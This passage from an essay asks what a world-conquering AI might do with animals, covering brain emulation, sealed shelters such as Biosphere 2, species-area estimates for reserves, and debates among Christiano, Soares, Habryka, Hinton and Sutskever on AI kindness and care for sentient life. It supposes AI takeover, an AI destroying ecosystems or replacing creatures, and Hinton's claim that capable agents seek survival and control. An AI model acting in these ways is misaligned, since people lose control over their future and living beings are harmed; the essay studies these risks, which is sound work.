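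For animals, it seems better to ask whether the copy's life goes well from the animal's own point of view. Owners and vets already decide for animals in roughly this way. It is fairly easy to tell whether a dog is content, but much harder with a fish. Fish sense pressure and the movement of water along their bodies, and if the emulation got those signals wrong, the fish might be in constant distress without anyone noticing. An AI that could not check this would have some reason not to run the copy at all.

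Consent to the scan would also not cover everything that came later. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that puts digitized people in a simulated environment and leaves them alone, which lets the first people to master the system rule it permanently. Those rulers could copy, alter or delete emulated animals.

Even if the copy is happy, the original animal may not have been spared. Suppose an AI scanned a whale without injuring it, ran the copy in a simulated sea and then boiled the original. The copy's existence would do nothing for the whale that died. This problem is easy to miss with present methods because researchers scan only dead brains, so the original and the copy never exist at the same time. People who think that memories and character make someone who they are may still say that the whale lives on in the copy. Greenblatt can let people decide this for themselves, but someone else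 would have to decide for the whale.

The case is weaker for animals whose brains differ little from one another. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of their male fly's neurons to cell types in earlier maps of other flies. If one fly's brain could stand in for nearly any other's, an AI might scan a single fly of each species and run as many copies as it liked. That would keep the species in digital form, but every other fly now alive would die without being copied.

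## People kept in shelters or on reserves

People who keep their bodies need air, water, food and waste disposal. An AI could meet those needs inside a sealed shelter, or it could leave people an open area of land or sea as a reserve, along with whatever already lives there.

### Which species people cannot do without

Air is the most urgent need, and a single kind of organism can supply it. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) describes how the Soviet researcher Yevgeny Shepelev lived for a day in 1961 in a sealed chamber with about 30 liters of green algae, which provided all his air and water. Crops can also supply air, because a plant gives off roughly as much oxygen in making food as a person uses in burning it. Machines can do so without any organisms. Those on the International Space Station use electricity to split oxygen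 from water, and they filter out the carbon dioxide the crew breathes out.

A shelter only has to clean its water, because people do not use it up. Plants take in dirty water through their roots and release clean vapor, which condenses on a cold surface. BIOS-3, a sealed Soviet facility in Siberia, recycled more than 90% of its water, mainly this way. The space station uses filters and distillation, and according to Discover's *Life Under the Bubble*, NASA announced total water recycling there in 2009.

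Food is harder to make without living things. Early researchers hoped to feed crews on algae but found the taste too unpleasant. The two or three people in BIOS-3 grew wheat, potatoes, beets and other vegetables without soil, which gave them about half their food for up to six months, and brought in the rest, including dried meat. In principle, a factory could make sugars, fats and amino acids from carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen, and an AI with plenty of energy might prefer that to farming. Vitamin B12 would be more difficult. In nature only microbes make it. Chemists have made it from simple ingredients, but only in dozens of steps, so manufacturers make it with bacteria.

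Microbes are also the usual way to turn sewage and crop waste back into plant nutrients. A furnace could do much of this by burning the waste to carbon dioxide, water vapor and mineral-rich ash. The BIOS-3 crews never solved the problem of recycling waste, since they sent most of theirs outside.

A shelter would therefore probably contain microbes and crops, though a sufficiently advanced one might not need the crops. People would carry in some microbes anyway, along with the tiny mites that live in the pores of most adults' faces. But none of the four needs requires an animal. Bees come closest to being necessary, because many fruits and vegetables depend on them. However, rice, wheat and peanuts pollinate themselves, potatoes grow from tubers and bananas from shoots, and a robot with a brush could pollinate squash.

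Crops can produce more protein than livestock in the same space. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* calculates that a square meter yields 6 grams of protein a day from soybeans and 4 grams from rabbit meat. The study group still accepted some loss of efficiency to have chickens and other livestock. More recently, the designers of Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, chose mealworms, which can eat plant scraps. Volunteers lived there in shifts for 370 days in 2017 and 2018.

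### Eight people and 3,000 species under glass

In September 1991, eight people sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a glass and steel building in Arizona. It covered 1.28 hectares, a little more than two American football fields, and held a farm, living quarters and small versions of a rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh and coral reef. According to Edge Effects' *Biosphere 2*, the project's backers also saw it as a "Glass Ark" where they and thousands of other species could survive if the Earth became a dead planet. This is similar to the shelter in Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes, but with wildlife.

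The designers put in about 3,000 species, including bushbabies (small African primates), leopard tortoises, more than a dozen kinds of frog and lizard, about 40 kinds of fish and 150 kinds of insect. This was more than they expected to survive, so that if one species died out another might take over its role. The farm had goats, chickens, pigs and fish.

The first problem in Biosphere 2 was the air. Oxygen fell from 20.9% to 14.2% in 16 months, and the managers then pumped more in to protect the crew's health, according to *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one* (Allen and Nelson, 1999). Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's bare concrete absorbed much of it. The crew also had to keep carbon dioxide from climbing too high in winter, when the plants had little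 light. A molecule of carbon dioxide stays in Earth's air for about three years but stayed in Biosphere 2's for one to four days, according to *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (Nelson, 2018), so a small imbalance could quickly become dangerous.

In *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2*, crew members Silverstone and Nelson (1996) report that the farm met about 80% of the crew's food needs from 0.2 hectares. Animals supplied only 142 of the 1,823 calories it produced per person per day, or 8%, and most of that was goat's milk. The hens laid 257 eggs in two years. The pigs could not keep their weight up on the leafy diet available, and the crew got rid of them. Vitamins B12 and D ran short and the crew took supplements, which a factory could also supply.

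Most of the wild animals did badly. Within the first year or so, two bird species had disappeared and the number of flying insects had dropped sharply. By the end, more than a third of the species had died out, including most of the vertebrates and all the pollinating insects, according to Macmillan's textbook account, *A desert experiment gone awry*. The species that flourished were often ones nobody had chosen. Cockroaches multiplied and ate the crops. Some house sparrows evaded capture before the doors closed and were still living there well into the experiment.

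The animal that did best was the crazy ant, an invasive species that surveys had not found in 1990 or 1991 but that was abundant by 1993. Wetterer, Miller and colleagues (1999), in *Ecological dominance by Paratrechina longicornis*, report that by 1996 it made up more than 99.9% of the ants that came to bait. The other invertebrates still thriving in 1997 were armored millipedes and woodlice, tiny soil animals such as mites and springtails, and sap-sucking insects whose honeydew the ants ate. Surveys from 2018 found the crazy ant still abundant in every habitat examined (Dinell, Mathis and Bronstein, *Biosphere 2 Reexamined*, 2024).

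The survival of mites and springtails matters if one counts individual animals. Rosenberg and colleagues' estimate works out to about 67,000 arthropods per square meter of land. Biosphere 2's farm had 250 square meters per person, so at that density its soil would hold about 17 million arthropods per person. An AI that sheltered all of humanity with farms like this one would unintentionally save far more animals than there are wild fish, by Tomasik's guess. It would save almost none of these arthropods if it grew the crops in water, as BIOS-3 did.

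### What a better engineer could change

An AI capable of taking over the world could presumably avoid most of these failures. It could seal the concrete, regulate the air by machine and keep stray ants out. People have already corrected some of the mistakes. After engineers installed lamps and made other improvements, a second crew of seven grew all its own food for six months in 1994. In *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*, Allen, Nelson and Alling point out that designers now know to plan for the oxygen loss, and that the crews had only three years of a planned century of experiments. All three worked on the project and had reason to defend it, but the extinctions resulted partly from deliberate overstocking, and two years is a short time for a new ecosystem to settle.

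The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much wildlife an AI could keep indoors. British and Irish zoos and aquariums already keep more than 2,600 vertebrate species, and an AI could surely do better. It could use frozen sperm from animals that had died outside to prevent inbreeding. But a larger collection would need more space, food and cooling, however skilled the builder was.

Biosphere 2 is better evidence about what people need. Its crew lost weight but came out healthy, even though most of the vertebrates inside died. Wild habitats took up about two-thirds of the space, not counting the chambers that regulated air pressure. The building used an average of 800 kilowatts of electricity, or 100 kilowatts per person, a thousand times the power a human body uses. An AI that wanted to keep people alive with as few resources as possible would leave out the wild habitats. Better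 engineering would make animals easier to keep, but people would also need them less.

Keeping wild species took work even in a building designed for them. The crew pulled up invasive vines, cut the savannah grass because there were no large grazers, and removed lobsters and parrotfish when they threatened the reef's food chain. Nelson and colleagues say that diversity would have fallen without this work. An AI would have to do similar work for as long as the shelter lasted, and would have little reason to if it cared only about people.

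### How many species a reserve keeps

On an open reserve, nature could do much of this work unaided. Ecologists often use a simple formula to relate the size of an area to the number of species in it:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z determines how quickly species disappear as the area shrinks. If an AI destroys part of a habitat and leaves the rest, c cancels out:

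share of species kept = (share of area kept)^z

A common value for z is 0.25. Keeping 1% of the area would then keep 0.01^0.25, or about 32%, of the species in the long run. Species numbers fall this slowly because many species are widespread, so even a small area contains some members of each. The number of individual animals falls much faster, because if animals are spread evenly, a reserve covering 1% of the area keeps only about 1% of them. That would leave about 500 million of the world's roughly 50 billion wild birds.

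The share of species kept depends heavily on z. Ecologists usually find values around 0.15 for patches within a continuous landscape and 0.25 to 0.35 for islands. A new reserve would resemble a patch at first and gradually become more like an island. It might initially hold half the species, since 0.01^0.15 is about 50%. Small, cut-off populations would then die out from inbreeding, disease or a run of bad years, with no newcomers to replace them. At a z of 0.35, only about 20% of species would remain. These extinctions can take decades for birds and centuries for trees, so a survey made soon after a takeover would overstate how many species the AI had saved.

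The formula is least reliable when the reserve is a single block and the rest of the world is lost. Australia has about 5% of the world's land, so with z at 0.25 it should have about 48% of the world's land species, but it has roughly 6% of the mammal species. Each continent has many species found nowhere else, such as gorillas in Africa. Many small reserves spread around the world would protect more species than one large reserve of the same total area, but an AI that wanted to look after people might find one large reserve easier to run.

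The formula also does not account for animals that migrate. An Arctic tern breeds in the far north and spends the rest of the year near Antarctica, feeding along the way. A reserve that protected its nesting ground would not save it if the AI had destroyed its feeding grounds.

People would need room too. One percent of the world's land is about 1.5 million square kilometers, or 180 square meters for each person now alive. Biosphere 2's very productive farm used 250 square meters per person, so if everyone lived on such a reserve and grew their food there, the crops alone would not fit. The 32% figure applies only if the land stays wild, which would require far fewer people, a much larger reserve or food from elsewhere.

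An open reserve also shares its air with the rest of the planet, so it stays livable only if the AI limits heat and pollution from its industry everywhere. Keeping 1% of the land open could therefore require the AI to give up much more than 1% of what it would give up by leaving the whole Earth alone. If the AI accepted those limits, wildlife might also survive outside the reserve, in places the AI had not dug up or built on.

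### An enclave, a continent and the whole planet

The table compares three reserves, assuming that the climate stays livable. The small enclave is 1,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than Hong Kong. At Biosphere 2's yields it could feed about 4 million people if they farmed all of it. The continent-sized example is Australia, which would be almost as crowded as Bangladesh is now if everyone moved there.

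| Group | Small enclave | Australia | Whole planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals | Mostly bats, rodents and other small species | Roughly 6% of species | All species |
| Ocean life | At most some coastal animals | Coastal animals, if the sea stays livable | All, if the seas are included |
| Insects | Vast numbers, but only local species | Local species, many found nowhere else | All species |
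| Livestock | Those already there or brought in | Mainly chickens, sheep and cattle, a small share of the world's total | All now alive |
| Pets | Those already there or brought in | Those already there or brought in | All now alive |

Large predators would be among the first animals lost from a small enclave, because a single male Siberian tiger can range over more than 1,000 square kilometers. Insects would do much better, since an area too small for one tiger can hold many millions of beetles. Only the largest reserve would protect every group, and even there, what later happened to the animals would depend on how people treated them.

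Most of the animals that survived on the smaller reserves would do so because of where they lived. If the AI chose Australia, kangaroos would survive but elephants would not. Camels would survive too, because settlers brought them to Australia in the 19th century and their descendants now run wild there. An AI choosing land for people would probably look for fresh water, good soil and existing cities, and the animals most likely to be in such places are rats, pigeons, cattle and dogs.

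Livestock and pets can move with their owners, but people do not need them to survive, so an AI that provided only necessities could leave them behind. The only animals almost certain to accompany people everywhere are parasites such as face mites. Whales, tuna and other open-ocean animals have the worst prospects because they would not fit in a shelter and a reserve on land would not include them. They would survive only if the AI also spared the seas.

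## An AI that gives weaker beings what they want

An AI might keep people alive just because it cares a little about what they want. Christiano calls this motive kindness and defines it as giving some share of one's resources, however small, to helping existing weak agents get what they want. A weak agent is a being that has wants but no power to defend them against the AI. The definition does not mention humans, so a cow could also qualify.

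### Why an AI might be slightly kind

In an online exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, give some weight to the wants of powerless creatures. For example, they care slightly whether actual cows get what they want, a concern that better-looking cow-shaped objects wouldn't satisfy. When people kill a cow, they do it for a gain that matters to them. Christiano thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to helping weak agents, with a small part of that going to cows. An AI with only a millionth as much kindness would still give a trillionth, which might be enough to keep people as uploads. He therefore finds it odd that anyone is confident an AI would fall short of that.

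He also expects an AI's motives to be as mixed as human ones, which gives kindness more chances to appear. Suppose an AI had a trillion separate motives of equal weight, each with one chance in a trillion of being kind. If the motives arose independently, the chance of at least one kind motive would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²) ≈ 63%

If the motives all came from the same source and were kind or unkind together, the chance would stay at one in a trillion. Real motives presumably fall somewhere between, and nobody knows where. The same calculation applies to worse motives. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth part kindness might not also have a trillionth part enjoyment of power over others. Christiano had set such motives aside because he was disputing the narrower claim that an AI would not care about people either way.

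His second reason for hope is that developers reward AIs for pleasing people and train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind. The counterargument he found most persuasive is that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter and could train the kindness out. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training.

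Of these two reasons, the human example is the stronger one for expecting an AI to spare animals, because it is a case of one species caring about others. Training mostly favors people, who write the text, judge the answers and complain about bad ones. Animals give no feedback, so a developer may reward an AI for being considerate to a customer who wants a lamb recipe but not for being considerate to the lamb.

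Soares calls the motive to give weaker beings what they want "pseudokindness", because he thinks "kindness" suggests too much, and he doubts that even people have it. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that led the fish to become wiser creatures who understood friendship. He argues that people who help weaker beings usually want to change them too, and that an AI would want different changes. He grants that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources on weak agents "in precisely the right way." He considers that unlikely, although the exchange moved him somewhat toward thinking that an AI would keep people and alter them instead of killing them.

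Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, expects that as an AI thinks harder about kindness, its kindness will stop reliably protecting the creatures that exist now. On reflection, he might see no reason to favor creatures alive now over others that could exist instead. His kindness might do nothing for living rats, or might serve some ideal rat unlike them, because he doesn't "really know what it means for a rat to want something." An AI might be just as unsure what it means for a human to want something. Habryka compares this to how people who stopped believing in gods also stopped caring what the gods wanted, without feeling that they had become harsher.

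Christiano replied to Soares that most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. Greenblatt told Habryka that most people, however long they reflected, would still want to preserve anyone who preferred not to cease existing. Both replies are weaker for rats than for humans. Christiano was imagining a species that could communicate clearly and had wants about as consistent as ours. A rat runs from a cat, but it probably has no preference about whether it exists next year.

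### Extending the argument to animals

If Christiano is right about people, someone could extend his argument to animals as follows:

1. The AI gives some share of its resources to helping existing weak agents get what they want.
2. Animals are weak agents.
3. The AI can find out what animals want and provide it.
4. The share is large enough once the AI has divided it among all the weak agents.
5. Therefore, the AI spares the animals.

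The dispute between Christiano, Soares and Habryka is mostly about premise 1. Competition also threatens that premise. Another participant argued that as AIs build more AIs, the ones best at seizing resources will multiply, and slight concern for the weak will fade. Greenblatt answered that an AI could stay competitive and keep its small kindness, for instance by putting off being kind until the competition was over. A coral reef would die during that delay, though people might survive it as stored brain scans.

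The AI's other motives could also outweigh its kindness. One reader objected to the cow example, arguing that people put far more into getting meat, cheese and eggs than into helping the animals that supply them. People slaughter roughly 300 million cattle a year, so their kindness, even if it exceeds a millionth, does not keep a cow alive when someone wants beef. An AI would have no use for beef, but it might want the land that cattle live on.

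### Where having wants begins

Premise 2 is easiest to accept for chimpanzees. One at a Swedish zoo gathered stones before opening time and threw them at visitors hours later, so it seems to have wanted something and planned for it.

A Pacific salmon uses smell to find the stream where it hatched and leaps up rapids to reach it. It behaves as if it badly wants to spawn, and soon after spawning it dies. An AI that helped a salmon spawn would not be prolonging its life. With ants, it is not obvious whether the worker or the colony has the wants. Most workers never breed, and many die defending the nest. If the colony is the agent, an AI could satisfy it while thousands of workers died, and would have far fewer agents to look after.

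The hardest case may be *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, found that the worm chooses as if it were maximizing economic utility, meaning its choices fit the model economists use for a shopper who picks the best option available. In the experiments of *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study*, worms that came upon thin patches of bacteria passed up the first several before feeding at later ones. Their decisions depended on hunger and on what they had recently found.

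Worms even discount food that takes more effort to eat, according to *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*. Faults in the worm's dopamine signaling disrupt this, as they do in rodents. An animal that ranks its options, weighs effort and gets less choosy when hungry passes many of the tests for preferences one might apply to a cow. But the worm may only be leaving one kind of food patch sooner than another, which is the mechanism the paper proposes. A worm that followed this rule would appear to dislike effort even if it had no attitude toward it.

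Behavior alone therefore may not show which animals have wants, and Christiano's definition leaves the AI to decide. If it drew the line just below chimpanzees, it would protect very few animals. If it included salmon and other fish, it would be responsible for trillions of animals, and if it included nematodes, people would be a tiny minority of those it meant to help.

### Finding out what an animal wants

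Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* summarizes several standards for good behavior by an AI. The AI might do what someone tells it, do what the speaker meant, or follow the preferences a being's choices reveal. The first two require language, so with animals the AI would have to rely on their choices and other behavior.

Animals' choices show much of what they want from day to day. A cow that walks into the shade wants to be cooler, and an animal that struggles, flees or stops eating is objecting to something. But animals can rarely object in advance. If an AI announced that it planned to boil the oceans, people could refuse immediately, but a whale wouldn't object until the water warmed. Christiano suggests consulting the beneficiaries, but that would happen too late for the whale unless the AI could predict its reaction and cared about the prediction.

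It may be impossible to predict what an animal would want if it understood its options, even though its reaction to heat is easy enough to predict. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people devoted to doing what ants want. The people stand in for a superintelligent AI and the ants for humanity, but the stories also apply to real ants. In one, people spear anteaters but never learn any medicine, so they can only watch as disease destroys the colonies. In another, they understand the disease and are allowed to lead infected ants away, but not to use an antifungal, because no ant could understand that. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they knew what people know. It concludes that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies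 develop faster.

Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be much like an ant. Some researchers want an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and the researcher Adrià Moret proposes including sentient animals. This proposal faces the same difficulty, because we can imagine a person becoming better informed and remaining the same person, but it is harder to imagine this of a herring.

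An AI could know that it should not boil the oceans without settling any of this. One participant in the debate with Habryka made a similar point about fish. Helping fish might mean making them feel good, keeping them in natural surroundings or not intruding on them, but some option is probably better by all three standards than killing them. This answers much of Habryka's worry about rats. But the option that is best by every standard might take far more resources than the AI is willing to give.

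### Predators and their prey

Even if the AI knew what every animal wanted, it could not easily satisfy them all, because a heron wants to eat the frog that is trying to get away. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* describes what it would take to look after both predators and prey. The AI would feed predators vegetable protein or laboratory-grown meat, which many snakes would accept only if it wriggled. Small machines would follow the predators to stop them from killing anyway. Most of these predators would be tiny, such as beetle larvae a quarter of an inch long. Internal parasites would need living tissue grown without working nerves. Since fewer animals would starve or get eaten, every species would also need birth control.

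Removing predators would not solve the problem. After people eliminated wolves from much of Europe and North America, deer multiplied and ate the bark off young trees, and many other species declined. In the sea, almost every animal large enough to see eats other animals, so removing predators there would leave few visible animals.

An AI with a small amount of kindness might give each animal some of what it wants without guaranteeing it a long life, just as a person who feeds songbirds in winter does not usually go after the hawks that eat them. Premise 3 would then be only partly true.

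### Dividing a fixed budget

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants "people" to get what they want but counts nearly all life forms as people, with about equal weight. It might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer this as one example of how things could go wrong with an AI that cares slightly, not as a prediction.

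The arithmetic is just as bad with arthropods. If an AI gave each of the 10¹⁹ soil arthropods that Rosenberg and colleagues estimate the same share as each person, people would together get

8.2 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under a billionth of the budget. The uncertainty in the arthropod count puts the share anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 billionths. Adding the nematodes in the world's topsoil, of which there may be over 400 billion billion, would cut it to about a fifty-billionth.

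How bad this would be for people depends on when they receive their share. A trillionth of cosmic resources is at least a billion stars, so a billionth of that is most of one star. A star like the Sun gives off far more energy than eight billion people could use. But people have to survive the industrial expansion first. If the AI used their share to delay its expansion, it could wait about an eighth of a millisecond, based on the rate Ord gives for galaxies passing out of reach.

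The same cool climate keeps both people and mites alive, so for a livable planet, this calculation is wrong to treat each creature's share as going to something separate. If the AI pooled all the shares, it could use them all for delay, and a trillionth would again be enough for almost two days, however many creatures benefited. A concern for mites might then help people, because nearly everything alive on Earth would need the AI to limit the heat. But people would lose out if the AI preferred to move the small animals somewhere else, such as a tank of bacteria, which might be ideal for nematodes but have no room for anything larger.

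An AI could give more weight to complex minds to avoid being swamped by small animals, but ants might still outweigh people. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* tests this approach using an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, more than two million for every person. Fayle and Klimes (2022) emphasize in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* that the number is uncertain. Artificial neural networks improve roughly with the logarithm of their size, so one might weight each animal by the logarithm of its synapse count. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant about 10⁸, which gives them weights of 14 and 8. With these weights, the ants together would outweigh people by more than a million to one.

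The essay gets a workable result only by weighting each animal according to the resources it needs. A society that spent $1 million a year on each person would then spend about 10 cents on each ant. The essay calls this weighting a fudge factor, chosen for its result. It also considers giving every species the same total and dividing that among its members, but then the AI could make each remaining member better off by letting the population shrink.

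Kindness in Christiano's sense would not lead to some of the essay's worst outcomes. The essay warns that an AI trying to create as much well-being as possible would replace people with ants, since the resources that support one person could support millions of ants. An AI that wanted to help the agents already alive would not have that reason to replace them.

The table shows the share people would get under different rules. Each row includes only the groups listed, so adding other animals would usually reduce that share.

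| How the AI divides the budget | Groups counted | Share for people |
|---|---|---|
| Equally by head | People and soil arthropods | 0.8 billionths |
| By logarithm of synapses, using an ant's weight for every arthropod | People and soil arthropods | 1.4 billionths |
| Equally by head | People and wild fish | 0.0008% to 0.08% |
| By number of neurons | People and soil arthropods | About 1.3% |
| By body mass | People, livestock and land arthropods | About a fifth |
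| By ability to state a preference | People | Nearly everything |

The body-mass figure follows from Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that land arthropods weigh about as much as people and livestock combined, and from the fact that livestock outweigh people by nearly two to one. This rule and the neuron rule would leave something substantial for both people and animals, but the last rule would leave animals with almost nothing. Taken literally, it would also exclude babies. Few people would accept that, but an AI might still adopt something close to the rule. Developers train AIs largely on written requests, and an AI that learned to be kind by answering them might not recognize a want that nobody had put into words.

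### Leaving animals alone

Vladimir Nesov suggests starting with non-interference. As a first approximation, a kind AI would treat a being and its environment as a closed computation and let it run indefinitely. He thinks that framing the goal as satisfying preferences encourages an AI to keep intervening. He finds it more useful to ask which outside influences a being can encounter without being corrupted by them.

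Leaving animals alone in their natural surroundings suits ecosystems better than granting their wishes. The AI would not have to know what a frog wants, take sides between frogs and herons, or decide whether a mite counts. Frogs, herons and mites are part of one another's environment, so an AI that left one of them alone in its natural surroundings would have to leave the others alone too.

Leaving habitat alone would give animals only some of what they want. A forest supplies food, mates and shelter, but also predators, parasites and hard winters. Elephants raid crops and gulls follow fishing boats, which suggests that many wild animals would take an easier living if they could get one. An AI that was kind in Christiano's sense would therefore have some reason to do more than leave their habitat alone. Still, most forest animals would be much better off with an untouched forest than with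 none.

It is hard to say where an animal's environment ends. A seal that rests on sea ice depends on the temperature of the whole planet, so an AI could kill it by running factories on another continent. Strict non-interference would therefore rule out most heavy industry on Earth, and would require the AI to give up more than any other option. An AI that wanted to give up less could define the environment more narrowly. It could also take Nesov's "computation" literally and move the animals and their surroundings onto a computer.

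It also matters whose environment the AI has in mind and how far that environment extends. If the AI applied the rule only to people, animals would count as part of the surroundings, and people could treat them as they liked. If it decided that the human environment was a city with farms around it, the rule would not protect a distant rainforest.

Non-interference would be worst for farmed animals, because they depend on people's daily care. A caged hen cannot find its own food or water, and a lactating dairy cow needs regular milking. If an AI uploaded every farmer with their consent and then left the farms alone, the fans and water pumps would stop when the power failed. Most of the about 24 billion land animals on farms would then die of heat, thirst or hunger.

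## An AI that cares about humans alone, or about all sentient beings

An AI might keep people alive because it cares how their lives go, rather than because it wants weak agents to get what they want. It might care about humans because they are human, or it might care about every being that can feel. An AI of either kind would refuse to poison a city's reservoir. If the poison killed only fish, the AI that cared about humans alone would object only if people ate the fish or would miss them.

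Developers test AIs mostly on requests that affect people, and in those cases an AI that cares only about humans would give much the same answers as one that cares about all sentient beings. A developer could therefore train an AI that reliably protected people without knowing which kind it was. The difference might first show after a takeover, when the AI decided what to do with the oceans and the animals in them.

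An AI that cares about humans alone would protect animals at most indirectly, so they would survive only if the people it spared wanted or needed them. One that cares about all sentient beings would protect animals directly, but it would give people no priority and might let them die if enough other beings would benefit. Most people's concern is somewhere between the two, and an AI's might be too.

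### Maternal instincts toward people

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed a form of AI care directed only at people. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk he gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton said that any capable AI agent will try to stay alive and gain more control, so people should not expect to stay safe by dominating it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AIs a mother's concern for people. He thinks most such AIs would choose to keep this instinct because they would not want people to die.

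Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts concerns human survival and leaves open what would happen to other species. Real mothers are a discouraging example, since a lioness feeds her cubs by killing other animals' young. An AI that felt this way about people would treat animals mainly as food, companions or dangers. It might keep the family dog because a child loved it, and wipe out malaria mosquitoes and venomous snakes. It would have reason to keep the climate mild if people lived outdoors, but much less if they lived in shelters or as uploads. People could ask it to save the whales, but it might refuse, as a mother sometimes refuses her child.

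Human parental feeling extends to other species. Many people are fond of puppies and seal pups, partly because their large eyes and round faces resemble a baby's. If an AI's maternal instinct extended to animals in the same way, it would probably help seals more than herring and not help mites at all.

### Why care for sentient life might be easier to build

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, prefers the wider kind of care. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies should try to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically." He thinks there is a case that this would be easier than building one that cares about human life alone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

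1. The AI will itself be sentient.
2. The most efficient way for a mind to model others is with the same circuits it uses to model itself.
3. Empathy emerges from modeling others this way, and human empathy for animals is an example.
4. A sentient AI would therefore tend to care about other sentient beings, whatever their species.

People dispute premise 1 for the same reasons they dispute whether uploads can feel. The argument might hold without it, since an AI could use the same machinery to model itself and others even if it felt nothing. Premise 3 is harder to defend, because a con artist may understand a victim very well without caring about them. People have the kind of empathy Sutskever describes, yet they slaughter about 80 billion farmed land animals a year. Sutskever allowed that people may not have enough empathy for animals.

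The argument also suggests that an AI would feel most for the beings most like itself. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and it has no body, so it may have more in common with a writer than with a fish. It would have even more in common with other AIs.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that AIs would be the main beneficiaries. He expected trillions of them, and eventually quadrillions, which would make humans a very small fraction of sentient beings. He doubted that care for sentient life was the right target if the goal is for people to keep some control over the future.

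If there were a quadrillion sentient AIs, there would be only about eight people for every million AIs. Whether the AIs would also outnumber animals depends on which animals can feel. A quadrillion is the high end of Tomasik's rough range for the number of wild fish, but there are about 10,000 times as many land arthropods. If mites can feel, AIs would be the majority of sentient beings only if they multiplied much further or most of the mites died.

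Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best, but he thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest AI, though he didn't know how. He warned that if a very powerful system pursued care for sentient life single-mindedly, "we might not like the results." Later in the interview he said the first superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people or be democratic, or some combination of these. A combination would partly answer Patel's objection, because an AI could care about all sentient beings and still give people extra weight.

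### What an AI that cared about sentient beings would do with nature

An AI that cares about wild animals might still destroy the places they live in. Brian Kateman, who co-founded a nonprofit that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argues for "sentient alignment" in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*. He wants AIs to act in the interest of every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He writes that this might mean closing zoos, banning animal testing or "destroying nonessential ecosystems to reduce wild animal suffering." Kateman quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks a benevolent superintelligence would be a good outcome even if the interests of animals or AIs sometimes outweighed those of people.

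Many people who work to protect animals would be appalled by the destruction of ecosystems. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on wild animal welfare, notes that conservationists and animal rights advocates generally think it best to leave wild animals alone. People who focus on welfare want to reduce suffering when they can do so responsibly, whether or not humans caused it. These groups have little to argue about now because few large interventions are possible, but a powerful AI could make many possible within a few years.

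The AI's choice would depend partly on whether it thought most wild lives were worth living. If it did, it could leave forests and seas alone. If it thought the lives were bad but could be improved, it might give animals contraceptives so that fewer young were born to starve, or wipe out some parasites. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether screwworms, flies whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, would be worth preserving. It also asks how much a species is still worth preserving once people have modified it. An AI that edited deer to feel less pain would spare the species in some sense, but the deer and their forest would gradually become different.

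An AI might have to decide whether to spare wild animals before it knew enough about them. Wild Animal Initiative says researchers do not know how sentient the vast majority of wild animals are or how to measure their welfare. It expects AI to speed up theory and computer modeling more than experiments on live animals, since AI cannot yet collect blood samples in the field. A careful but uncertain AI might leave nature alone while it studied the question. But an AI intent on expanding rapidly could boil the oceans before a slow experiment on fish was finished.

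Wild animals would be in the most danger from an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible and did not mind whose it was. Such an AI might replace them with minds it expected to be happier, probably running on computers. It might even see waiting as a moral mistake, because at Ord's rate a year's delay would lose it the energy of at least 200 billion stars. An AI planning to run happy minds on that energy would probably not give it up to save the Earth's wildlife or, by the same reasoning, people living outdoors.

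An AI that cared only about beings already alive would have no reason to replace them, but it might do nothing for the next generation. It could let every living sparrow die of old age, unharmed, and still preserve none of their descendants.

Sutskever's first premise makes replacement more likely. An AI that believed it was sentient would presumably believe other programs could be too. It could run happy minds as software, without soil, water or a mild climate, and might see a rainforest as an inefficient way to support such minds. An AI that thought only living tissue could feel would have a reason to keep living bodies and their habitats.

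### How language models judge harm to animals

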